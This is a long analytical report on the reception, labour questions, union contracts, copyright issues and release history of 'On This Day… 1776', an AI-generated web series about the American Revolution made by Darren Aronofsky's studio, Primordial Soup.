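Some of this follows from the format. In under five minutes, "The Flag" has to introduce a king, a parliament, a rebellion, a general, an army and a flag, so somebody has to keep telling the audience who the characters are and where they are. Actors filmed on location would have had the same lines. A writer could have avoided the problem by covering less, for example by staying with Washington for the whole episode. It is harder to tell whether the fast cutting comes from the format or the use of AI, because short shots also hide a video model's mistakes.

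Critics disagreed about whether the episodes tell a story. Kotaku's reviewer granted that they do, but compared the result to a History Channel promo and the camera movement to the work of "a drunken sloth". The review in heise online found no coherent narrative. Landymore thought the series resembled an overlong advertisement, and argued that AI is only suited to films that stitch together generic, loosely related shots. That claim is too strong, because the scene between Franklin and Paine is a conversation, which is dull but not a montage.

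The New Republic's critic also couldn't think of anything AI had allowed the filmmakers to do that they couldn't have done otherwise. The review quotes the technology writer Anil Dash, who observed that AI spares programmers the drudgery and leaves them the creative part, while in other creative fields "it has the opposite effect". The critic suspected that the work of making the series with these tools had left less room for other creative decisions. This is speculation, but it fits the production's own account, since a team that spends weeks looking for takes with a usable face has less time to consider whether the scene is any good.

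Dais Johnston of Inverse called the series "soulless" because no living people on screen take the place of the dead, as they do in traditional re-enactments. Romans staged naval battles in flooded amphitheatres, survivors of the Little Bighorn re-enacted their own defeat, and hobbyists still put on period shoes and fight old skirmishes. Actors did voice the parts in the series, though.

### Why it mattered that this was Aronofsky

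Much of the anger was disappointment with Aronofsky. The New Republic's critic could hardly recall a moment from his films without also recalling the physical sensation of first seeing it. Aronofsky shot most of his early work, up to *Black Swan*, on 16mm film, a narrow format with visible grain. The critic was surprised that the same filmmaker was behind something so "disembodied".

Other critics were less polite. Landymore thought Aronofsky had almost certainly destroyed his credibility even with devoted fans. The Daily Dot quoted one such fan on X, who had spent most of 2025 "going to bat for" him. Dark Horizons reported that fellow filmmakers joined in the criticism, including TV showrunner Steven S. DeKnight.

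These critics may blame Aronofsky too much, since he is credited only as executive producer and may not have chosen many of the shots. But he founded the studio and the series was promoted under his name, so he can't reasonably object when critics name him.

Aronofsky's work extends beyond grainy, low-budget films. Pearl points out that he also made a film for the Sphere, the Las Vegas venue with an enormous wraparound screen. It took $44.5 million in a single quarter, more than U2's performance there, and Pearl thought videos of the audience's reactions made it look like money well spent. People were happy to watch Aronofsky experiment with technology when the result was spectacular, but "On This Day… 1776" offered less spectacle, with close-ups of men in wigs.

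### The case for the series

In a statement at the launch, Time Studios president Ben Bitonti described the series as an early look at thoughtful, artist-led use of AI, "not replacing craft, but expanding what's possible", and said it let storytellers go where they couldn't go before. His company distributes the series, so he was unlikely to criticize it. He didn't identify a scene that only AI could have provided, so he left The New Republic's question unanswered.

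TechRadar argued that AI could let filmmakers with tiny budgets attempt period drama. Its article was even-handed about the result and left open whether the series would become a model for later work or a "cultural footnote".

Kane Parsons is the sort of filmmaker this argument is about. He taught himself visual effects on a poor laptop with Blender, a free 3D program, and went on to direct *Backrooms*, one of the notable debuts of 2026. But he told Variety that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could, and that he gets no creative enjoyment from using it (Fortune, 2026). Other beginners may feel differently, but his career shows that a young filmmaker without money could already get started without generative AI.

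Favourable reviews are hard to find, but a few reviews were mixed. PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) describes the characters as generally well rendered and is more critical of the jarring cuts. No Film School's *WTF is Darren Aronofsky Doing With His New AI Revolutionary War Show?* approves in principle of combining AI with human actors and editors, but calls the result awful.

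The warmest praise in The Daily Dot's round-up came from Nick St. Pierre, who wrote on X that the gap between ordinary AI content on the site and what a "true storyteller" could make with the same tools was "truly insane". He may well have been right. He was comparing the series with other AI videos, and it can easily be better than those while still being worse than *John Adams* and the work of Ken Burns, which the critics compared it with.

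Aronofsky had not directly addressed the backlash when The Nightly reported on it. According to heise online, he regards the series as an experiment in how filmmakers can use AI. That is a reasonable defence of a rough start, since later episodes of an experiment should improve as the artists learn and the tools get better. But the studio released the films as finished episodes, on a major magazine's channel and for a national anniversary, and reviewers judged them accordingly.

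Pearl still disliked the series in late July. He wrote that many of the films, particularly those with Franklin, were even less appealing than the one he had picked to remind readers of the series. He is only one hostile reviewer, and he didn't compare early episodes with late ones, so his opinion doesn't show that the series failed to improve.

### What the view count and the comments can't show

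The first episode had 85,000 views after four days, according to The Drop's *Time Studios and Darren Aronofsky use AI to tell the story* (2026). Time's channel had 1.52 million subscribers. Even if each view came from a different subscriber, fewer than 6% of subscribers had watched.

View counts don't show whether people liked the series or why they watched it. Articles calling it hideous also linked to it or embedded it, so much of the audience may have arrived expecting to laugh. One YouTube user quoted by eWEEK wrote, "The comments are the only piece of entertainment here," which suggests that some stayed for the mockery.

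The comments were mostly harsh. eWEEK quoted several, including "Primordial Slop" and "Use real people". A Bluesky user wrote that nobody could think this was better than "putting two real actors in chairs", according to Kotaku, and a YouTube commenter would have preferred amusement park animatronics.

People who comment aren't typical viewers, though. If 1,000 different people had left comments in those four days, that would look like widespread protest but amount to only about 1% of the views. Someone who mildly enjoyed four minutes about George Washington has little reason to comment, while someone with a good joke about slop can expect people to read it. YouTube tends to put popular comments near the top, so later visitors see the best jokes first and may copy their tone.

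The hostility crossed political lines. The New Republic leans left, and the conservative Daily Wire also covered the ridicule, in *‘Black Swan’ Director Mocked For AI-Generated Series About The American Revolution*. The reaction therefore can't be fully explained by dislike of patriotic television on the left or of Hollywood on the right.

To find out what a general audience thought, someone would have to show an episode to a random sample of people and ask them. Time could also check how many viewers watched to the end, since YouTube gives channel owners that information. If most people who started "The Flag" finished it, that would be some evidence that viewers liked it more than the comments suggest, though a few would have finished it despite disliking it.

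### Did people dislike the pictures or the AI?

Nearly every reviewer knew beforehand that AI had made the series. The studio announced it, YouTube labeled the videos as AI-made, and most headlines led with it. The reviews therefore can't show how people would have reacted to the same pictures if they hadn't been told.

Many of the complaints don't depend on knowing that the series was made with AI. The garbled "America" on Paine's title page is wrong no matter who made it, and anybody can see when lips don't match a voice. Viewers also recoiled from near-human faces in animated films 20 years earlier.

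But critics also blamed AI for things people had done. Kotaku's reviewer wrote that most of the "slop sensibility" came from subtle sources, such as voices that don't modulate in a lively way, but union actors recorded those voices. If people wrote the script, the Guardian made the same mistake when it joked about ChatGPT. The performances and the lines may be bad, but the critics took them as signs of AI, probably because they already knew it was involved.

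Kotaku's reviewer also asked "why so many buttons?", as an example of the nonsensical details that AI invents. Military coats of the 1770s did have many buttons, in rows down the lapels and on the cuffs and pockets. The model may well have put some where they don't belong, but viewers who saw the same coat in a costume drama would be more likely to assume that the wardrobe department had done its research.

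Some critics' objections didn't depend on how the series looked. PC Gamer's reviewer wrote that before the current wave of AI they had perhaps never seen anything "literally without value", and described the tools as lie machines running on stolen art. Smoother skin wouldn't change that judgement. Critics who hold this view aren't necessarily biased about the pictures, just as someone who refuses to buy a stolen painting may still agree that it is beautiful. A later section covers the complaints about artists' work and jobs.

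Researchers usually separate the two reactions by showing the same work to two randomly chosen groups and telling one that a person made it and the other that AI did. Any difference in their ratings must then come from the label. The film-technology podcast Denoised discussed a study of AI-generated stories that found a bias against AI involvement. That finding makes a similar bias against AI films plausible, but it can't show how large the bias would be. Readers of a story don't see waxen faces, so the label may influence them more than it influences viewers of a film with obvious visual faults.

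The test would be hard to run on "The Flag" because half the participants would have to believe that animators had made it by conventional means, and the faces might reveal the use of AI. Researchers could avoid this problem by using only shots that people in a separate trial failed to identify as AI. The result would then apply to the best shots in the series, not to the ones people complained about.

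*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used AI technology from the company Runway to automate rotoscoping, which means tracing parts of filmed footage so that effects artists can work on them separately. According to Duke University, the film largely escaped criticism for this, perhaps because it came out eight months before ChatGPT and had such obvious practical effects. Its reception shows how little audiences mind AI they don't notice, but it isn't much of a guide to Aronofsky's series, because rotoscoping doesn't create faces that viewers might dislike and few viewers in 2022 were looking for AI.

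### "Young Washington"

"Young Washington", a closer comparison, opened in American cinemas on 3 July 2026. Directed by Jon Erwin for Angel Studios and Wonder Project, the two-hour drama follows Washington's early military career. It stars William Franklyn-Miller, with Ben Kingsley and Andy Serkis in supporting roles, and cost about $20 million.

Erwin told Variety, in an interview republished by Hiru News, that he used AI to alter or extend about 100 shots. For a scene in which Washington nearly drowns in an icy river, he filmed the actors with a raft and fake ice in a 50-foot pool in Ireland, then used AI to help make the wider views. He also used AI to make rented cannons appear to fire and to generate some establishing shots. Erwin filmed two company employees in ordinary clothes, and his team turned them into British soldiers on horseback. His rule is to film everything he can for real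 and use AI to enlarge it.

Pearl contrasted the film with "On This Day… 1776". He wrote that the film's makers had "smuggled in a ton of AI effects" without attracting much attention, and that critics had generally found it fine, if generic.

A week before the film opened, *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics* (Tan, 2026) gathered complaints from people who had noticed signs of AI. Robert Kojder of Flickering Myth saw "unmistakable, hideous generative AI" in the battles. The military historian Alexander Burns had suspected AI since 11 June, when he saw clips of the fight at Fort Necessity. One soldier had a percussion cap, a firing device invented about half a century later, and another had a left-handed musket. A viewer at a preview stayed for the credits to check his suspicions and found a list of AI artists. These people spotted something wrong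 on the screen before Erwin's interview appeared, so the pictures alone were enough to put them off, or at least to make them suspicious.

It didn't do the film obvious harm. Opening-night audiences polled by the research firm CinemaScore gave the film an A. By late August it had taken $47.1 million in the United States and Canada, according to The Numbers' *Week Domestic Box Office August 28, 2026* (2026). That is only a modest success, because cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales and the budget doesn't include advertising.

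"Young Washington" used less AI than Aronofsky's series, but the two differ in almost every other way too, so we can't tell from their receptions whether audiences accept AI in small doses and reject it in large ones. If the film's shots average five seconds, it has about 1,440 of them, and about 7% used AI. It shows real actors' faces, which avoids critics' main complaint about Aronofsky's series, and it had two hours to tell its story. Its opening-night audience had paid to see a patriotic film from Angel Studios, and people who hate AI or patriotic films had mostly stayed at home, whereas anyone could watch "The Flag" for free and leave an insulting comment. Erwin's film also came out five months later, when the tools were better, and it wasn't attached to a director whose fans felt let down.

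Erwin said some of his critics had mistaken conventional visual effects for AI. The claim serves his interests, but it is quite believable. Brian Orndorf, a reviewer quoted by Tan, complained of "iffy CGI (which looks like AI at times)" without claiming to know which it was. By the summer of 2026, "it looks like AI" could just mean that an effect looked fake.

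## What does the series mean for actors, animators and the artists whose work trains the models?

"On This Day… 1776" gave work to writers, voice actors, a composer, editors, sound mixers, colourists and AI artists. It did without people a costume drama usually needs, such as on-screen actors, extras, camera crews, set builders and costume makers. It also did without most of the specialists who model the figures in a conventional computer-animated film, give them digital skeletons and control how they move.

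The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has negotiated rules on AI performers, but they offer little to the on-screen actors missing from this series, because the rules don't cover a generated figure with a human voice. The artists whose work trained the models are in an even weaker position, because American law is unsettled on whether AI companies need permission to train on their work, and many of these artists don't own the films they worked on.

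### Did the series replace anyone?

Time Studios president Ben Bitonti says AI used this way is "not replacing craft", a claim that TVBEurope's *Darren Aronofsky employs Google DeepMind to recreate the AI-merican Revolution* also reported. He is right if nobody would have paid to film the series. In that case, no costume maker lost a job when the studio generated Washington's coat, and the composer and voice actors got work that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

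That is plausible for a scene of an army on a hill, but less so for one of Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Paine talking indoors, which two actors or a few animators could have done. Salesforce might also have spent the money on another project that employed more people.

The effect on employment depends on how many AI-made series would otherwise have been filmed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filmed series employs 50 people and an AI-made one employs 15. Making 100 series with AI then creates 1,500 jobs. If 30 of those series would otherwise have been filmed, 1,500 jobs are also lost, and total employment stays the same. If more than 30 would have been filmed, employment falls. Film workers as a whole can therefore lose out even when most AI productions would never have been filmed.

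The new jobs also go to different people. A costume maker can't easily become an AI artist. Someone who chooses between generated coats does part of a costume designer's job, but without a workshop or a team of cutters.

"Young Washington" is a clearer case of AI replacing performers than Aronofsky's series. The production used AI to turn company employees into mounted British soldiers. It was already filming actors in period costume, so it could have filmed the scene with two hired riders instead.

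### What do the figures on jobs show?

The best-known forecast for the industry came from CVL Economics, a consultancy, which surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups. It predicted that generative AI would disrupt about 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, or 21.4% of the total. The estimate is based on managers' expectations, and the groups that paid for it had an interest in warning about AI. Even with 2026 nearly over, the forecast is hard to check, because a job can be "disrupted" without disappearing.

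AI probably didn't cause most of the film industry's recent job losses. Employment in the motion picture industry in Los Angeles County fell about 30%, from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, according to federal figures that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. In the same period, writers and actors went on strike, streaming companies ordered fewer shows, and producers moved work to cheaper places. Google didn't unveil Veo 3 until May 2025, so video models of the kind used on this series came too late to explain the drop, but they could make it harder for those jobs to return.

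Freelancing provides stronger evidence of an effect. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, a 2025 paper in Management Science, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing website between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators came out, posts for image work such as graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% compared with jobs that AI was less able to do. This comparison removes the effect of changes across the whole website, such as a general fall in demand after the pandemic.

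Many animators do 3D modelling, so the result is relevant to them. But clients on such websites often want a single logo or object, and that work is easier to replace than a job on a team that works together for two years. The data also end before video models were very useful, so the study can't show how they have affected film work since.

The large studios say they haven't really begun replacing on-screen actors with AI. During the 2026 contract talks, two studio sources told TheWrap that using AI performers was still hypothetical for them (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). The studios were resisting a proposed charge on AI performers at the time, so they had a reason to play down the prospect.

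### Which union contract covered the series?

Primordial Soup hasn't disclosed which contract covered the voices. It was almost certainly a union contract, because SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for a producer that hasn't signed one. The union has separate agreements for filmed television and television animation, among others. The series is hard to classify because the actors voiced the characters as they would in animation, but the characters are meant to look like filmed people.

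The series was "voiced by SAG actors", but if the union's animation agreement applied, they had no guarantee of earning at least its minimum rates, known as scale. Under the 2023 terms, scale covered an animated programme made for a free, advertising-supported service only if it ran for at least 11 minutes and cost at least $25,000 a minute, according to a contract summary by SAG-AFTRA (2024). The episodes, at three to five minutes, are too short to qualify.

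The filmed-television agreement probably wouldn't have guaranteed union minimum pay either. It leaves pay open to negotiation for online programmes below certain budgets, according to a passage on very short dramas for phones in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The studio may well have paid more than it had to, but the union label alone doesn't show that it did.

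### What the 2023 terms required

SAG-AFTRA won its first general rules on AI performers in the film and television contract that ended its 2023 strike. Its *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) narrowly defines a "Synthetic Performer" as a figure that gives the clear impression of being a real performer, but not an identifiable one. The definition excludes figures voiced by a person, digital replicas (copies of particular actors) and figures in roles for which the producer has hired a human performer.

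A producer who wanted to use such a figure in place of a union performer had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The contract didn't ban the practice or set a price.

George Washington in "The Flag" doesn't meet this definition, because an actor voices him. So even if the film and television contract applied, the studio had no duty to bargain over his face and body.

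Some of the silent soldiers around him could count as synthetic performers if they look real enough, since nobody voices or plays them. The contract would require notice only if the producer would otherwise have engaged union performers, and Primordial Soup could reply that nobody would have filmed the scene without AI. It could also point out that the rule applied to productions that began "principal photography" after a certain date, and this one involved no photography.

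The same contract separately protected extras. On television productions in the areas with the higher limit, its terms for background actors applied to the first 25 hired each day, and producers couldn't use digital copies of extras to avoid filling those places. That rule covered copies of people who had come to work, but didn't address crowds generated from a prompt.

The animation contract's protection was broader in one respect, because producers had to notify the union and bargain whenever they used a "synthetic voice" instead of a voice actor, even for a talking animal. They also needed an actor's consent to use that actor's name in a prompt to generate a voice.

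Voice actors also had some protection against digital copies of their voices. This matters in a series with recurring characters, because a producer with hours of recordings of the actor who plays Washington might be tempted to clone the voice for the next episode. Under the film and television contract, an actor's rights over a replica depended on whether people could recognise the actor in it. SAG-AFTRA changed the test for animation, where actors often disguise their voices, so that it was enough for business records to show whose voice the producer had used.

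### Do union rules explain the human voices?

The A.V. Club wrote that the trailer had "a human voice cast to satisfy union contracts". This probably reverses cause and effect. An independent studio that hires no union members can usually make a film without a SAG-AFTRA contract. Primordial Soup needed one because it wanted union actors.

Even with a contract, the studio could have asked to use AI voices and bargained over the price. Its temporary AI tracks probably did not break the animation rule, because the actors' recordings replaced them.

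Reputation explains the use of human voice actors better than union rules do. The New Republic noticed how insistently Aronofsky's team pointed out that every voice actor belonged to the union. The studio's motto, "soup, not slop," would have been harder to defend if the studio had generated the voices too. The rules may still have had some influence, since hiring an actor avoids the time spent bargaining.

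The A.V. Club also claimed that the characters were "obviously stolen" from real performers. It said Franklin looked like Anthony Hopkins, a reader of *Common Sense* like Dominic West, and George III like Jeffrey Jones in *Amadeus*. These likenesses are weak evidence, because viewers easily see a famous face in an old man with long grey hair, and a model trained on many films may produce something close to an actor without anyone asking for it.

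An artist could also have typed an actor's name into the prompt, though nobody has shown that one did. The 2023 film contract required the actor's consent if a producer used their name and a facial feature in a prompt to make a synthetic performer with that recognisable feature. But the contract didn't count an AI figure voiced by a human as a synthetic performer, and it exempted uses that the First Amendment protects, including some in docudramas and historical works. An actor who objected to Franklin's face would have had to rely on state laws against the commercial use of a person's likeness, which often have similar exceptions.

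### The terms in force in December 2026

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new film and television contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% in favour, according to the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). The new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The tenth episode of "On This Day… 1776" appeared on the last day of the previous contract's terms.

The union had been expected to ask for a payment known in the industry as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union actor would have earned. This would have removed much of the saving, and the studios refused.

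They agreed instead that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the producer has to show that value in comparison with both a real actor in person and a digital replica of one. If a producer says a stunt is too dangerous for anybody to perform, the union can answer that a digital replica of a consenting, paid actor could do it just as well.

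If the producer breaches these terms, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages larger than the wage a human would have earned. That is an improvement on 2023, because a producer who risks paying only the wage has little to lose by breaking the rule. But TheWrap reported that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. He may be right about a film with an expensive shooting schedule, but a studio that generates everything on computers would find a month's delay much easier to handle.

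The new definition still excludes any figure with a human voice. Another studio could therefore use Aronofsky's method today without proving that its AI faces add anything. The rules may even encourage this, since a producer who hires a voice actor doesn't have to meet the union's conditions for the rest of the performance. That could help voice actors and hurt on-screen actors.

SAG-AFTRA members also ratified new television animation contracts on 29 October 2026, with 94.5% in favour, and the terms apply retroactively from 1 July (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026), published before the vote, explained that the deal adds the AI protections from the new film and television contract and keeps those written for voice actors. The contracts cover the people who voice cartoons. Animators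 have a different union, so the contracts do not protect the people who would have drawn characters such as Washington.

### Does the footage rest on "stolen art"?

PC Gamer described AI tools as running on "stolen art", and The Mary Sue noted that artists around the world were accusing such models of plagiarism. Google hasn't published a list of what it trained Veo on. In June 2025 it confirmed to CNBC that it trains its models on some YouTube videos, and said it honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

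People who upload a video to YouTube give the company a licence to use it, but they can license only what they own. If a fan posts a scene from a film, the fan's agreement with YouTube doesn't give Google permission from the film studio, let alone from the animators.

On 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the series began, Disney's lawyer David Singer sent Google a letter accusing it of using Disney's works to train AI models without payment, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025). TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reported that Disney named Veo and Nano Banana in the letter and demanded that Google identify the works it had trained on. Disney also complained about the models' output, and Cartoon Brew mentioned characters from *Frozen* and *The Lion King*.

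Google removed the videos that Disney had flagged. HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* quotes Google's statement to Variety that it uses "public data from the open web" and offers copyright owners ways to control their content. "Public" here means accessible to anyone, and most films and drawings that are accessible online are still under copyright. One of the controls, Google-Extended, lets website owners opt out of some AI training, but it doesn't help illustrators whose pictures are on other people's sites. The other, Content ID, finds copies of films on YouTube but doesn't change what a model has already learned.

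Disney's complaint about characters doesn't apply to "On This Day… 1776", which contains no Disney characters. If the artists used Veo, the complaint about training would apply to every shot they made with it, even one of an eighteenth-century general, because Disney objects to copying that took place before anyone wrote the prompt.

Making the film with care doesn't avoid this problem either. FutureParty reported that the AI used on "Ancestra", the studio's earlier film, was trained only on original work made for the film. That can be true only of the extra training the team gave the image model, because Imagen and Veo were general models already trained on far larger collections.

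### Is training on copyrighted work legal?

In the United States, whether companies can legally train models on artists' work without asking them depends mainly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco gave the first major rulings on generative AI in June 2025, both in cases brought by authors. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly "transformative", meaning it used the books for a very different purpose. He didn't excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors had produced too little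 evidence of harm. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

Chhabria's argument is the greater threat to a video model. A historical drama made with Veo could compete for viewers with the dramas that Veo learned from. Alsup compared such competition to that from schoolchildren taught to write well, and thought neither was the law's concern. Critics of "On This Day… 1776" might doubt that such a poor series competes with anything, but a court would look at everything people make with the model, most of which could take work from people even if it isn't good.

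The US Copyright Office took a position between the two in a pre-publication report in May 2025, concluding that some training is fair use and some isn't. In its view, commercial use of huge numbers of works to make material that competes with them goes beyond fair use, especially if a company obtained the works illegally. President Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. Courts can consider the office's opinion but don't have to follow it.

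Calling the work "stolen" therefore goes further than the law has established. If the word means that companies used artists' work without asking, it fairly describes much AI training. Defenders of the practice reply that filmmakers also learn from films without asking permission. The comparison is partly reasonable, since nobody owns a style of lighting, but a film student doesn't copy millions of videos or sell the resulting skill to everyone at once for a few dollars a clip.

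A victory for Disney wouldn't necessarily help the artists. Animators employed by a studio generally don't own what they draw, so any licence fee would go to the company. The week it complained to Google, Disney announced a $1 billion deal that let OpenAI use more than 200 of its characters. The new SAG-AFTRA contract requires studios to tell the union if they sell performances to an unaffiliated company for training a publicly available AI model. The union can then ask for a meeting about payment, "if any". This requirement doesn't cover AI companies that take performances without buying a licence.

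### Who can own an episode?

In the United States, the studio can copyright an episode as a whole, but probably not every picture in it, because copyright there protects only what a human has created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in a case brought by Stephen Thaler, who had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. Because Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, the case didn't settle how much a human has to contribute.

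The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. Its approach gives roughly these results for an episode of "On This Day… 1776".

| Part of the episode | Is it protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes | People wrote it, by the production's account |
| Voices | Yes | Actors gave the recorded performances |
| Score | Yes | Jordan Dykstra composed it |
| Edit | Yes, as a selection and arrangement of shots | Editors made creative choices about order and timing |
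| A shot generated from a text prompt alone | Probably not | The artist didn't control how the model carried out the prompt |

The writers, actors and editors have probably signed their rights over to the studio in their contracts. Google doesn't claim ownership of what users generate under its terms, but that doesn't give the studio a copyright in a shot if the shot can't be copyrighted.

The closest copyright precedent is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and pictures from the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the words and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual pictures. The same reasoning fits an episode well, because an episode arranges shots in a sequence much as a comic arranges pictures on a page.

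The weeks that artists spent on repeated takes do little to strengthen a copyright claim. The US Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, since it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over them. In 2023 the office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture, without a disclaimer for the AI-generated part, although Jason Allen had entered at least 624 prompts to make it. An artist who generates 40 takes of Washington on Prospect Hill has a weaker claim than Allen did.

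A photographer who takes 300 pictures of a bird and keeps one owns that picture, even though the photographer didn't control how the bird held its wings. One could reasonably argue that someone who picks one of a model's many outputs should own it too. The Copyright Office treats the cases differently because a photographer shapes the picture directly by choosing the position, the lens and the moment, while someone writing a prompt describes what they want and leaves most of those choices to the model. The distinction is less clear for an artist who specifies the framing, the camera movement and the first frame, as some of Veo's controls allow.

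The studio could strengthen its claim to a shot by putting more human work into it. If an artist drew Washington by hand and gave the drawing to the model as the first frame, the studio would keep its rights in whatever parts of the drawing were still visible in the video. An AI-generated first frame wouldn't have that effect. Changes after generation count as well. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an AI-made picture whose creator had selected and regenerated one area after another. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces, not the pieces themselves.

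Reposting all of "The Flag" would therefore infringe the studio's rights in the script, performances, music and edit. But someone who used five silent seconds of Washington on the hill in their own film might not infringe anything, because the studio would have to show which parts of the shot a person had made, and it has never published a record of that.

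## What became of the series and its studio after the launch?

"On This Day… 1776" ran to at least ten episodes in its first five months, fewer than half as many as a weekly schedule required. Time posted the tenth, the latest with a clear release date, on 30 June 2026, and it is uncertain whether more followed. The series' studio, Primordial Soup, had sold a little over $11 million in shares to investors by mid-July.

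### How many episodes came out?

TheTVDB lists release dates for the first five episodes, and TIME numbered the ninth and tenth in its YouTube captions.

| Episode | Date of the event | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Flag | 1 January | 29 January | 28 days |
| 2. Common Sense | 10 January | 29 January | 19 days |
| 3. The Guns of Ticonderoga | 26 January | 11 February | 16 days |
| 4. Dreams of Doubt | 22 February | 26 February | 4 days |
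| 5. Massacre Day | 5 March | 17 March | 12 days |
| 6 to 8 | Unclear | Between 17 March and 17 June | Unclear |
| 9. Betsy Ross and the flag | No exact date | 17 June | None to measure |
| 10. Jefferson and the Declaration | 4 July | 30 June | 4 days early |

A weekly series that opened with two episodes on 29 January should have reached 23 by the end of June and 46 by early December. The studio missed the schedule immediately, taking 13 days to release the third episode. The pace then slowed, with episodes six to nine taking 92 days in total, or about 23 days each.

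The releases got closer to the anniversaries of the events they depicted, mainly because the studio skipped a lot of history. Releasing one episode every two or three weeks, it could pass over most of what happened in the spring of 1776 and still have an episode ready for Independence Day. The tenth episode, about the writing of the Declaration, came out on the Tuesday before the holiday, with "July41776" among its hashtags.

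The public record is clear only up to that point. TheTVDB's list stops at the fifth episode, but its editors last changed the page on 27 March, so the list isn't evidence that the series ended early. The studio had promised to continue through December, which would have covered the British capture of New York and Washington's crossing of the Delaware. Both events would suit the series' theme of a revolution that nearly failed.

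### Did people keep watching?

The first episode had 85,000 views after four days. The ninth had 2,233 and the tenth 1,522, according to copies of TIME's posts on Gondola, a website that collects creators' work. At face value, views fell by more than 97%.

The figures may not be comparable, because Gondola doesn't date its counts. If it recorded them within hours of each release, they can't be fairly compared with a four-day total. The first episode also benefited from press coverage in several countries, so the audience would have shrunk even if later episodes were much better. A fair test would compare each episode's views after the same number of days, and check them against Time's other videos from the same week.

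The tenth episode, about Jefferson, drew one comment for every 52 views, while the ninth drew one for every 140. The Jefferson episode seems to have provoked people more, though the numbers don't show whether they were amused, impressed or annoyed.

### Did the episodes get better?

Calling the series an experiment implied that it would improve, but it is hard to tell whether it did, because most critics reviewed only the first two episodes. Pearl's only comment on the tenth, in late July, was a joke at its expense, and he gave no reasons. After saying he wouldn't bet against the studio, he wrote "But then again, it did make this" above the video.

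The descriptions show that the series changed. "The Flag" is made to look like filmed drama, with a lifelike Washington on a hill. In the tenth episode, a bare-chested George III, still wearing his crown, fights Thomas Jefferson in the style of Japanese animation, with the ghost of the philosopher John Locke on Jefferson's side. This episode is probably also a little longer than the earlier films, since the last of its five chapters starts at 5 minutes 13 seconds and TheTVDB lists the earlier films at four or five minutes.

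The drawn style avoids several of the problems critics complained about in January. Anime faces have no pores or fine wrinkles for the model to lose. Viewers are also used to simple mouth movements that only roughly match the words, and a drawn king looks too unlike a real person to fall into the uncanny valley. The style was a sensible choice, but it doesn't show that the studio had learned to make convincing human faces. A late episode in the original style would be better evidence.

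A fist fight is still hard for a video model to generate because two bodies move quickly and keep touching. The studio may have been more confident by June, or it may have relied on anime conventions such as held poses and sudden cuts to hide the difficult moments.

The fight is also a better answer to the complaint that AI had added nothing to the series. The scene would have been hard to film with actors in costume, but conventional animators could have made it, so the case for using AI is again about cost.

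The two late episodes are very different as history. Nobody will think Jefferson really punched the king, so that scene can't mislead viewers the way Washington's invented roll call can. TIME's chapter title "Natural Rights vs. Divine Rule" is doubtful, because George III held his throne under an Act of Parliament, and Locke's side had won the argument over divine right in England almost a century earlier. The colonists' quarrel was with the powers that king and Parliament claimed over them.

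The ninth episode is more worrying. In its caption, TIME promised the "untold story" of how Washington turned to Betsy Ross, a Philadelphia seamstress, for a flag. The story is one of the most often told of the Revolution, and it is probably a legend. Ross's grandson made it public in 1870, and historians have found no document from 1776 that supports it, although Ross certainly sewed flags for Pennsylvania's navy. In the same caption, TIME described the series as the "brutal, human truth" beneath the myth that viewers learned at school. Unless the episode casts more doubt on the story than the caption does, the writers had become less careful since January, when they at least worked from Washington's letters.

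### The $11 million

In mid-July, Primordial Soup notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, that it was seeking to raise $15 million. Gonzalez reported that the company had a little under $4 million left to sell. The filing lists Aronofsky and his producing partner, Dylan Golden, as executive officers.

The document is a Form D, which companies file when they sell shares privately under an exemption from the usual registration rules. According to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024), it is due within 15 days of the first sale, which is when the first investor becomes irrevocably committed. The SEC's *What is a Form D?* (2026) adds that a company still selling after 12 months must update the form every year.

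Under these rules, if the studio filed on time and this was its first notice for the offering, the first investor committed no earlier than the last days of June, around the release of the tenth episode. By then the series had received five months of bad reviews, which the investors could have read before they signed. They bought nearly three quarters of the shares within about two weeks, which suggests that Aronofsky and Golden had lined up most of the buyers beforehand.

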